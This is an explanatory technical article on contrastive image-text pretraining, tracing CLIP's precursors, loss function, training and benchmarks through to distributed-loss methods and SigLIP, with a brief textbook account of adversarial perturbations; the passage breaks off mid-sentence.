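# Contrastive image-text pretraining: CLIP, its successors, and the attacks that the shared embedding space allows

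## Learning images from captions before 2021

Contrastive image-text pretraining trains two neural networks together, one on pictures and one on text, until the numbers computed from a picture match those of its own caption better than those of other captions. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), published in 2021. Such a model can sort photographs into categories it wasn't trained on, rank a large collection against a typed phrase, or supply the visual input to a chatbot. The numbers also give an attacker a single target, because altering a picture so that they shift changes how every downstream program interprets it. The basic attack and most of CLIP's ingredients existed before CLIP.

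### Vectors, similarity and loss

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into one vector, an ordered list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters an image encoder as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines them and passes on the results. The last layer outputs a much shorter list, typically several hundred numbers, called the image's embedding. A text encoder produces an embedding of a sentence in the same way. If training has made the two kinds of embedding comparable, they lie in a shared embedding space.

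Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To calculate it, we scale both vectors to length 1, multiply them entry by entry, and add the results. If embeddings had only two numbers, a photograph of a dog might have the embedding (3, 4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8). If the caption "a dog on a beach" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1, the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

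Softmax turns a set of such scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Usually one first divides the scores by a number τ, the temperature (its inverse, 1/τ, is the logit scale). With two more captions, the example looks like this:

| Caption | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
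| a dog on a beach | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 48% | 97.3% |
| a cat on a sofa | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 34% | 2.7% |
| a bowl of soup | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 18% | under 0.01% |

The cross-entropy loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. At τ = 0.1 the loss here is 0.03. If the cat caption had been the correct one, the loss would have been 3.6. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which is how much and in which direction the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats with new examples.

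The temperature matters because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and softmax over such a narrow range is nearly flat. With 1,000 candidate captions and τ = 1, the correct caption could get at most about 0.7% of the probability, even if its embedding matched the image's perfectly and all the others pointed the opposite way.

For most of the 2010s the image encoder was a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches, so a 224-pixel-square image with 16-pixel patches becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned position embedding to record the patch's place in the picture. It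 also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, and the class token's final state serves as the embedding of the whole image. Unlike a convolutional network, this design has almost no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, so it needs more training data. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, the models scored a few points below comparable convolutional networks. After pretraining on 303 million images, the largest one reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. Names such as ViT-L/16 give the model size (here "Large") and the patch width in pixels.

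### From label lists to captions

An ordinary image classifier ends in a softmax over a fixed list of labels, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, the standard benchmark. Adding a category means collecting and labelling pictures of it and training again. The output layer also doesn't encode similarities between labels, such as a tiger shark being more like a bull shark than like a typewriter.

Text that already accompanies images is an obvious source of supervision, and researchers tried using it early. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, traces the idea to 1999, when Mori and colleagues trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents paired with images.

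In 2013, *DeViSE*, by Frome, Corrado and colleagues, took a step towards a shared space by mapping images into a space of word vectors. The team first trained a language model on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia, which gave each of about 155,000 terms a vector, with similar vectors for terms that occur in similar contexts. They then replaced the softmax layer of a trained ImageNet classifier with a linear map from the network's last 4,096 activations into the space of word vectors, so that a picture could be labelled by finding the nearest words. They trained the model to make each picture more similar to its own label than to any other label, by a margin of 0.1. When they instead only pulled each picture towards the right word, they got about half the accuracy, which they explained by noting that this simpler objective does nothing about a wrong word that lies even closer to the picture. Every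 contrastive loss since has followed the same reasoning, pushing mismatched pairs apart as well as pulling matched pairs together.

On the 1,000 classes used in training, DeViSE scored 54.9%, against 55.6% for the softmax classifier it was built from. Unlike that classifier, it could also name classes outside the training list. Given 1,589 labels absent from its image training, all close relatives of the training labels, DeViSE ranked the right one first for 6.0% of images and in the top twenty for 36.4%. This is called zero-shot classification, in which a model labels an image by choosing the class description with the most similar embedding, without training on the task. When Frome and colleagues added the 1,000 training labels to the choices, top-1 accuracy fell from 6.0% to 0.8%, because the model strongly favoured labels it had been trained to output.

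*Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings* (2013) describes ConSE, a second model from the same year, which does not retrain the classifier. It takes the classifier's top few predictions and places the image at a weighted average of those labels' word vectors. Both approaches use only labels, which lack the syntax and context of a caption. Later models used a sentence encoder for the text. *Survey of Visual-Semantic Embedding Methods for Zero-Shot Image Retrieval* (2021) credits Kiros and colleagues with pairing an ImageNet-trained convolutional network with an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, and lists VSE++ as an improvement to that model's loss.

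Systems that learned about images from captions mostly used captions that annotators had written for the purpose. *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data* (Li, Jabri and colleagues, 2016, usually cited as 2017) instead used 30 million Flickr images with English comments written by users. Its model, Visual N-Grams, had a dictionary of 142,806 phrases of one to five words, each with its own learned vector, and scored a phrase by the dot product of that vector with the image's features. For a phrase outside the dictionary, the loss fell back on the shorter phrases inside it. Working with phrases let the model distinguish "city park" from "Park City", which a model of single words cannot do.

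Li and colleagues then tested the model on existing benchmarks without further training, by matching each class name to a phrase. It scored 11.5% on ImageNet, which became the standard reference point for CLIP. Only 326 of the 1,000 class names were in the dictionary, and the model scored 35.2% on those. Since 35.2% of 326 classes is 11.5% of 1,000, the overall figure is what one would expect if the model got almost nothing right on the other 674. The limited vocabulary was therefore a large part of the problem, which a text encoder that can read any string avoids. However, the term "zero-shot" overstates the result, because the image network started from weights already trained on ImageNet labels.

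### The loss that CLIP inherited

CLIP's objective came from metric learning, where the aim is to put pictures of the same thing, such as two photographs of one car model, close together. The usual losses compared each example with one mismatched example at a time. Sohn argued in *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective* (2016) that this slows training, because an example pushed away from one wrong class can end up close to another. His N-pair loss compares each example with one match and N − 1 mismatches at once, using what is effectively a softmax and cross-entropy.

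The N-pair loss takes its mismatches from the other pairs in the batch, the set of pairs processed together in one training step. If a batch holds N matched pairs, all from different classes, each pair can use the partners in the other pairs as mismatches. This takes 2N passes through the encoder instead of N(N + 1), so the 72 pairs that Sohn used need 144 passes instead of 5,256. In a test on 333 car models, where the task was to pick the true match from among 71 mismatches, the N-pair loss succeeded 76% of the time. The older loss, which uses one mismatch, succeeded 49% of the time, or 65% with specially selected hard mismatches.

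Sohn chose not to scale his vectors to length 1, because that would confine the dot products to between −1 and 1 and make the loss hard to optimise. This is the flat-softmax problem again. Later image-text models do scale their vectors to length 1, and they solve the problem by dividing the dot products by a small temperature.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave this type of loss the name it usually goes by, InfoNCE, and a theory. Their models learned from speech, images and text by picking the true continuation of a sequence out of N candidates. They proved that the ideal score for a candidate x in context c is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), that is, how much likelier x is in this context than in general. Carried over to captions, a phrase that would suit any photograph earns little, and one that suits only this photograph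 earns a lot. They also showed that

I(x; c) ≥ log N − L,

where L is the loss and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much x and c reveal about each other. The loss cannot go below zero, so a batch of N can never certify more than log N of shared information. That is a theoretical reason to want large batches.

Putting pictures on one side of this loss and text on the other was the contribution of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*. Their method, ConVIRT, learned from X-rays and the reports that radiologists write about them anyway: about 217,000 image-text pairs for the chest and 48,000 for bones. A convolutional network encoded the image and a BERT language model, already trained on clinical notes, encoded one randomly chosen sentence of the report. For image embedding vᵢ and text embedding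 uᵢ in a batch of N pairs, the image-to-text loss is

−log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, uᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, uₖ)/τ) ],

with the sum running over all N texts. This is the calculation from the dog example, with the other reports in the batch as the wrong captions. An image with its own text is a positive pair, and an image with another image's text is a negative pair. A second loss runs the other way, from each text to all the images, and ConVIRT minimises a weighted average of the two.

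On four diagnostic tasks, ConVIRT's encoder with 10% of the labels matched or came within about half a point of an ImageNet-trained encoder with all of them. More important for the history of CLIP, Zhang and colleagues also compared ConVIRT with a model trained on the same data that took an image and a text as joint input and predicted only whether they belonged together. When the query was a radiologist's written description, 57.5% of ConVIRT's top ten images were correct, against 14.5% for the other model and 12.5% for chance. When the query was another image, the gap was much smaller, 42.9% against 36.6%. Both models had learned to represent X-rays, but only the similarity-based loss had put text and images into one usable space. The test set was small (eight conditions, 200 candidate images each), but its size is unlikely to explain so wide a gap in text-to-image retrieval.

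Raising the temperature τ from 0.1 to 1 cut accuracy from 57.5% to 31.0%, a drop as large as the arithmetic suggests. Batches of 16, 32 and 128 gave 55.8%, 57.5% and 50.3%, so the largest batch did worst at this scale, contrary to the theory. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

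Training computes how the loss changes with each weight while the picture stays fixed. The same calculus can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues used this to find adversarial perturbations, which are changes to photographs that were too faint for a person to notice but made good image classifiers give wrong answers.

The perturbation budget (ε) is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. Researchers usually state it in units of 1/255 because ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour. With ε = 4/255, no value may move by more than four levels. Changes this small can matter because there are 150,528 values to move. If each one affects some output score at an average rate of 0.001 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1), moving all of them by 4/255 in the directions that help the attacker shifts the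 score by roughly 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.016, or about 2.4. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the score by less than 0.01. This is why a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a perturbation that nobody can see.

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search for an adversarial example. Starting from the original picture, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and uses it to take a small step. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed value, which is the "projection", and then repeats the process. In an untargeted attack, the steps raise the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on a label the attacker has chosen, which for an ordinary classifier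 must come from its fixed list.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to compute the gradient. Without the weights, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations often transfer, even between networks trained on different images. The attacker can also use a query attack, sending many slightly altered pictures to the target and working out from its outputs alone which changes help. OpenAI released CLIP's weights, so anyone can make white-box attacks on the encoder and then try the same perturbations on closed systems as transfer attacks.

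## How CLIP was trained in 2021

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. Its loss function was close to ConVIRT's, and both encoders were existing designs. The biggest change was that CLIP trained on over 1,000 times as much data as ConVIRT. With that much data, Radford and colleagues could simplify ConVIRT's method by starting both encoders from random weights instead of pretrained ones, using each text whole, and varying the images only by a random square crop.

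### Collecting 400 million pairs

No existing dataset of captioned photographs was both large and clean. MS-COCO and Visual Genome have good captions, but for only about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M, a collection from Flickr, has 100 million images, but many of the titles are camera-generated file names and many of the descriptions are exposure settings. Radford and colleagues kept only the photographs with a natural-language title or description in English, which left about 15 million.

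The team therefore built a new dataset, WebImageText, from a list of 500,000 queries. They started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added pairs of words that appear together unusually often, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any missing entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They then searched the internet for images whose accompanying text contained one of the queries, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query.

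The cap of 20,000 pairs per query keeps common words from dominating the dataset. The 400 million pairs average 800 for each of the 500,000 queries, so the cap affects only terms more than about 25 times as common as the average.

The query list also included the terms in WordNet, which is where ImageNet, the main benchmark, gets its class names. The team had in effect searched for pictures of every ImageNet class. They didn't use ImageNet's labels, but CLIP was far less likely than Visual N-Grams to be tested on a class name it hadn't seen in training.

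OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on. In the model card on Hugging Face's *clip vit large patch14* page, OpenAI states only that the pairs came from crawling "a handful of websites" and from existing datasets such as YFCC100M. The datasheet for *LAION-5B*, an open dataset created so that others could train similar models, describes OpenAI's pairs as private. Outsiders therefore can't check which pictures CLIP learned from, or whether anyone had planted false captions among them.

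### The two encoders

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, five with a ResNet as the image encoder and three with a vision transformer. A ResNet is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The five were ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and three enlarged versions that need roughly 4, 16 and 64 times the computation of a ResNet-50. The transformers were ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Four of the eight show the range of sizes:

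| Image encoder | Image width (pixels) | Image encoder parameters | Text encoder parameters | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 38 million | 63 million | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50x64 | 448 | 420 million | 202 million | 1,024 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 88 million | 63 million | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 304 million | 123 million | 768 |

After the main training run, the team trained ViT-L/14 for one more pass through the data with images 336 pixels wide, which raised the number of patches from 256 to 576. This version was the most accurate, and the headline results below come from it.

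The text encoder is also a transformer. The basic version has 12 layers and 63 million parameters, and the team made it wider, but not deeper, for the larger image encoders. The text encoder converts each caption to lower case, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds a start marker and an end marker. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, as in OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Only the end marker can therefore attend to the whole caption, and its final vector represents the caption.

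The paper gives the maximum text length as 76 tokens, but the default in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository is 77. That includes the start and end markers, which leaves 75 tokens for the caption. The figure of 76 may include only one of the markers, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The released models use 77, which is also the default in Hugging Face's implementation. The limit was ample for web captions and became a problem only when researchers wanted to use CLIP with longer descriptions.

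The image and text encoders output vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and those dimensions have unrelated meanings. CLIP multiplies each vector by a separate learned matrix (a linear projection) so that both have the same number of dimensions. For ViT-L/14, the image projection reduces 1,024 dimensions to 768. ConVIRT had used a small nonlinear network for this step, but Radford and colleagues noticed no difference in training efficiency and used the simpler linear projection. CLIP then scales both vectors to length 1.

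### The loss and one row worked by hand

For a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes the similarity of every image with every text, which fills an N×N matrix. Row i holds the similarities of image i with all the texts, and column i holds those of text i with all the images. The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and text j, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ { log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ] + log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ] }.

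The first logarithm is ConVIRT's image-to-text term, taken along row i, and the second is its text-to-image term, taken down column i. CLIP weights the two directions equally, so swapping the images and the texts leaves this symmetric cross-entropy unchanged.

CLIP learns the temperature τ along with its other weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues had set it by hand. The code stores a number t and computes the logit scale as exp(t) = 1/τ, as Xia and Liu (2026) note in *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, a set of university course slides. The exponential keeps the scale positive. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, a logit scale of about 14, and capped the scale at 100 because training became unstable otherwise.

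Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.25 with two others. Dividing by 0.07 gives scores of 4.29, 2.86 and 3.57. Raising e to these powers gives 72.7, 17.4 and 35.6, which add up to about 125.6, so the correct caption gets 72.7/125.6 = 0.58. With a logit scale of 100, the scores are 30, 20 and 25, and the same calculation gives 0.993:

| Caption | Cosine similarity | Probability, τ = 0.07 | Probability, logit scale 100 |
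|---|---|---|---|
| the image's own | 0.30 | 0.578 | 0.993 |
| second wrong caption | 0.25 | 0.283 | 0.007 |
| first wrong caption | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.00005 |

The similarities are the same in both columns, and none of them is high. At a logit scale of 100, small differences in cosine similarity determine the output, because a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and a lead of 0.023 multiplies them by ten.

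OpenAI documents the released models' scores as cosine similarities times 100, so training had evidently pushed the scale up to its limit. In the repository's usage example, CLIP compares a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and gives them probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. These probabilities imply that the picture's cosine similarity to "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than to "a dog". A probability of 99% therefore means only that a caption fits the picture somewhat better than the others on the list, not that it fits well.

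The batch size helps explain why the logit scale rose so far. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs per batch, so each image has 32,767 wrong captions, compared with two in the worked row. If all the wrong captions had equal similarity, the correct one would need a lead of τ × ln(32,767), or 10.4τ, to get half the probability. At the starting temperature, the required lead is 0.73, which is very hard to achieve because cosine similarities can't exceed 1. At a logit scale of 100, a lead of 0.10 is enough.

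The temperature also affects which mistakes the model learns from. The derivative of a row's loss with respect to a wrong caption's similarity is that caption's probability divided by τ. In the worked row at τ = 0.07, the derivative is 4.0 for the wrong caption with similarity 0.25 and 2.0 for the one with similarity 0.20, so training lowers both similarities. At a logit scale of 100, the derivatives are 0.67 and 0.005, and the closest wrong caption accounts for over 99% of the correction. Late in training, the loss mostly separates pictures from captions that almost fit them.

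The loss counts every pairing of an image with another image's caption as a mismatch. Some of these captions do fit, since a random batch of 32,768 web images can easily contain two photographs that the same short caption would describe.

### Why OpenAI chose matching over captioning

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to write captions. It paired an image encoder with a 63-million-parameter transformer that predicted the caption word by word, and it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted only the words in the caption, ignoring their order (a "bag of words"), reached the same zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet about three times faster. The team then kept the bag-of-words text encoding but replaced the prediction task with the contrastive one, which made training about four times faster again.

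"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, argues that predicting the exact words is needlessly hard. One photograph of a dog on a beach might come with "a dog on a beach", "Rex's first swim" or "Cornwall, August", and a captioning model has to spread its probability over all the possible wordings. A contrastive model only has to pick which of the available texts goes with the picture.

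Xia and Liu calculate that the two gains together make the contrastive model about twelve times as efficient as the captioning model. OpenAI's announcement gave a more cautious range of 4 to 10 times. Both figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a test of matching pictures to texts. They are good evidence for OpenAI's choice, but they don't show that image encoders learn less from captioning in general.

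### Batches and hardware

Each model went through the dataset 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion image-text pairs in about 390,000 batches. Each batch required a matrix of 1.07 billion similarities. The team divided this calculation among the processors, so that each one computed only the similarities needed for its own share of the batch. They also stored most numbers at half precision to save memory.

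The largest ResNet took 18 days to train on 592 V100 graphics processors (GPUs), and the largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256. The transformer was more accurate, with 3,072 GPU-days of training to the ResNet's 10,656. OpenAI estimated that the transformer was about three times as compute-efficient, and said that training its best model took a similar amount of computation to other large image models of the time.

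### A classifier written in words

The last layer of an ordinary image classifier is a matrix with one row of weights for each class. A class's score is the dot product of its row with the image's features, and training on labelled pictures sets the weights. Zero-shot CLIP has the same kind of linear layer, but the text encoder supplies the rows. For ImageNet, the user writes 1,000 descriptions, such as "a photo of a tiger shark", and encodes them to form a 1,000 × 768 matrix, which is the classifier. To classify a picture, CLIP multiplies the picture's embedding by this matrix and by 100, then applies softmax.

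The text encoder needs to run only once for each list of classes. After that, classifying an image takes no more computation than with an ordinary network. Adding a class means writing another description. Pretraining had prepared the model to classify images this way, because every batch was in effect a classification task with 32,768 classes, each with a text description and one example image.

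Softmax distributes all the probability over the listed classes, so the choice of list can matter as much as the picture. OpenAI tested CLIP on portraits with a list that combined race labels with degrading terms such as "criminal" and "animal". The model assigned about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under to the degrading categories. When the team added the class "child" to the list without changing the pictures or the weights, the share fell to about 8.7%.

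The wording of the class descriptions also affects accuracy. A class name alone is often ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer", a dog breed in one benchmark, can also mean an athlete. Single-word captions are also unusual. Putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. On specialised datasets, the team added context, such as that the label was a type of pet or that the picture was a satellite photo.

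Using 80 templates for each ImageNet class, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", and averaging their text embeddings raised accuracy by another 3.5 points. The average is a single vector per class, so the classifier is no larger and takes no longer to run than with one template.

These improvements weaken the "zero-shot" label a little. Radford and colleagues never changed CLIP's weights for a benchmark, but they acknowledge that they repeatedly checked results on full validation sets while developing the model. Someone with a new task wouldn't have thousands of labelled pictures for choosing between templates.

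### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2%, the same as the original ResNet-50 after training on all 1.28 million labelled images. Visual N-Grams had scored 11.5%, but Radford and colleagues caution that a better method doesn't explain the whole difference. CLIP had about ten times as much data, its image encoder needed nearly 100 times as much computation per prediction, and its training probably took over 1,000 times as much. When they trained a CLIP ResNet-50 from scratch on YFCC100M, the source of Visual N-Grams' data, it reached 11.5% within one day on a single GPU. CLIP's method therefore reached the same accuracy much more efficiently, and scale accounted for much of the remaining improvement. Model size also made a large difference among CLIP models, and Xia and Liu list 68.3% for the smaller ViT-B/16.

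To test more than ImageNet, Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP on 27 datasets with a supervised baseline, a linear classifier trained on each dataset's labelled examples using the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. CLIP won on 16 of the 27. The margins varied widely:

| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot CLIP compared with the baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | naming car models | +28.9 |
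| Kinetics700 | naming actions in video | +14.5 |
| ImageNet | naming everyday objects and animals | +1.9 |
| Flowers102 | naming flower species | −12.5 |
| CLEVRCounts | counting objects | −18.2 |
| GTSRB | recognising traffic signs | −18.4 |
| KITTI Distance | judging how close the nearest car is | −34.0 |
| EuroSAT | classifying land use from satellite images | −37.1 |

CLIP did best at identifying things that web captions tend to name, such as car models. People rarely caption a picture with the number of objects in it or the distance to the nearest car, and OpenAI found zero-shot CLIP only slightly better than guessing on those two tasks. Satellite images and close-up crops of traffic signs are probably also uncommon among captioned web pictures.

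The baseline was a fair test of whether zero-shot classification could be useful, but it performed far worse than the best supervised systems. Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computation to match those systems overall without labels.

Handwritten digits were a particularly clear failure for zero-shot CLIP. It scored 88% on MNIST, the classic test set for them, which is worse than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. The team searched the training data and found almost nothing that looked like MNIST. CLIP had learned from the web to read printed and rendered text, which ordinary ImageNet models can't do and which attackers later exploited, but this ability didn't carry over well to isolated handwritten digits. CLIP seems to recognise so many things because its training set is so varied, and to generalise less well to kinds of picture that the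 set lacks.

The image encoder's features often contained more information than the zero-shot classifier could use. A linear classifier trained on the best CLIP model's features beat the strongest public ImageNet model on 20 of 26 datasets. But a linear classifier on CLIP's features needed about four labelled pictures per class to match the zero-shot classifier on average. A text description specifies the class, while a single photograph of a dog on a beach could be an example of "dog", "beach" or "sunny day".

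CLIP's training set contained 400 million pictures from the internet, so it was bound to include some test images. Radford and colleagues built a duplicate detector and ran it on 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest change was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird species. Assuming that the detector found most of the duplicates, they explain very little of CLIP's accuracy.

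### Robustness to natural shifts, but not to an adversary

Classifiers trained on ImageNet usually lose accuracy on other pictures of the same classes. Researchers call the change in the kind of picture a distribution shift, and it is natural if the new pictures are unmodified images from another source, such as sketches or photographs of objects at odd angles. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet itself:

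| Test set | Pictures | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | original test images | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
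| ImageNet-A | photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen because a network very similar to ResNet-101 misclassified them. CLIP's lead is still large in the other rows, which don't have this problem. Across seven datasets that test distribution shift, CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

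OpenAI suspected that ordinary models learn patterns that help only on ImageNet. To test this, the team fitted a linear classifier for ImageNet on top of CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets didn't improve. The gain was specific to ImageNet, which supports the suspicion but doesn't identify the source of zero-shot CLIP's robustness. Radford and colleagues name the large and varied training set and the use of language as other possible causes.

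None of these datasets tests what happens when someone alters a picture to fool CLIP. Sketches and odd camera angles vary for reasons unrelated to CLIP's weights, and a model does well on them if it gets most of the pictures right. An attacker needs only one altered version that CLIP gets wrong, and can use the gradient to find it. CLIP could also learn to handle sketches and cartoons from the many examples on the web, but those examples didn't include perturbations computed against CLIP, because it didn't exist when OpenAI collected them.

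CLIP's training loss has no term that keeps an image's embedding stable when its pixels change slightly. Every operation from the pixels to the cosine similarity is differentiable, so attackers can use projected gradient descent on CLIP's image encoder just as they do on ordinary classifiers. In the diagram example, an attacker would only have to close a gap of 0.055 in cosine similarity to make "a dog" the top answer. An attacker can also target any sentence, not just a predefined class, because the text encoder turns it into a vector that the attacker can move the image's embedding towards.

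## Computing the loss across many devices, from 2023

CLIP's loss compares every image in a batch with every text, so doubling the batch quadruples the number of similarities. Memory was the obstacle for other groups that wanted larger batches than OpenAI's 32,768 pairs, or the same size on fewer processors. *DisCo-CLIP* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2023) kept CLIP's loss and divided the calculation more efficiently among the processors. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the softmax with a loss that treats every pair separately, and the resulting models are called SigLIP.

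### Where the memory goes

A batch of 65,536 pairs has 4.3 billion similarities. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take 16 GB and their gradients another 16 GB, for a total of 32 GB. Chen and colleagues used Nvidia A100 processors with 40 GB each, which also had to hold the encoders and their intermediate results. With the usual implementation, a ViT-B/32 ran out of memory at this batch size even on 64 A100s. The 32 GB estimate may be low, since Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Memory Barrier*, measured 66 GB for the loss at about the same batch size, when the model needed only 5.24 GB.

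In the usual setup, adding GPUs doesn't reduce the work each one does to compute the loss. Each of N GPUs has a full copy of both encoders and encodes B/N of the batch's B pairs. An operation called all_gather then copies all the embeddings to every GPU. For 65,536 embeddings of 512 numbers, this is only about 0.13 GB of data. But a GPU can't send gradients back through the copies to the GPUs that produced them, so every GPU computes the same B×B matrix to get complete gradients for its own pairs.

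Chen and colleagues call this the original CLIP training, which is a little unfair to OpenAI. Radford and colleagues had already divided the calculation of the similarities among their processors, though they gave few details.

### Splitting the loss exactly

From the point of view of GPU n, the batch consists of its own images and texts, Iₙ and Tₙ, and those on the other GPUs. If L₁ is the image-to-text loss and L₂ the text-to-image loss, the total is

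L = L₁(Iₙ, T_all) + L₁(I_other, T_all) + L₂(Tₙ, I_all) + L₂(T_other, I_all).

The term L₁(I_other, T_all) doesn't involve GPU n's images, so it gives them no gradient. Likewise, L₂(T_other, I_all) gives no gradient to GPU n's texts. It does give one to GPU n's images, because they are incorrect matches for the texts on the other GPUs. But those GPUs already compute that term for their own texts, so GPU n doesn't need to. The same holds for the gradient that L₁(I_other, T_all) gives to GPU n's texts.

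Each GPU therefore computes only L₁(Iₙ, T_all) and L₂(Tₙ, I_all), which need two matrices of size (B/N)×B. It then computes the gradients of these two terms for every embedding in the batch, including those from other GPUs. An all_reduce operation averages the gradients across the GPUs. Each GPU takes the averaged gradients for its own pairs and backpropagates them through its encoders.

Suppose there are two GPUs and four pairs, with pairs 1 and 2 on GPU 1 and pairs 3 and 4 on GPU 2. The gradient for image 1 comes from these parts of the loss:

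| Part of the loss | Computed on | Gradient for image 1? |
|---|---|---|
| matching image 1 to texts 1–4 | GPU 1 | yes |
| matching image 2 to texts 1–4 | GPU 1 | no |
| matching images 3 and 4 to texts 1–4 | GPU 2 | no |
| matching texts 1 and 2 to images 1–4 | GPU 1 | yes |
| matching texts 3 and 4 to images 1–4 | GPU 2 | yes, via all_reduce |

Each GPU here holds two 2×4 matrices, or 16 similarities, as many as in the full 4×4 matrix. The saving starts with the third GPU. In general, each of N GPUs holds 2B²/N similarities instead of B², which is a quarter as many with 8 GPUs and about 3% with 64.

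The method is exact, and Chen and colleagues checked this by training a ViT-B/32 with and without it from the same random seed, using batches of 32,768 on 64 GPUs. Both versions scored 51.64% on ImageNet. The method cut memory per GPU from 27.4 to 16.5 GB and training time from 13.4 to 12.1 hours. It also allowed batches of 196,608 on 64 GPUs, or 32,768 on only 8. The paper's abstract says that the original method needs 128 GPUs for a batch of 32,768, but the paper also reports running it on 64, so on that evidence the new method reduces the number of GPUs needed by at most a factor of eight.

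### A yes-or-no classification for each pair

With softmax, the probability of one caption depends on the similarities of all the others. Zhai and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed this dependence by turning every combination of an image and a text into its own yes-or-no classification. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts a score x into a probability between 0 and 1. For image i and text j, the score is t·sᵢⱼ + b, where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity, t is a learned logit scale like CLIP's, and b is a learned bias. The loss is

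L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t·sᵢⱼ + b) ),

where zᵢⱼ is 1 for a matched pair and −1 for a mismatched one. Training raises the scores of matched pairs and lowers all the others.

Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10. The reason for the bias is that matched pairs are so rare. In a batch of 32,768, each image has one matching text and 32,767 mismatched ones. Before training, the cosine similarities should be near zero, so the score is roughly equal to the bias:

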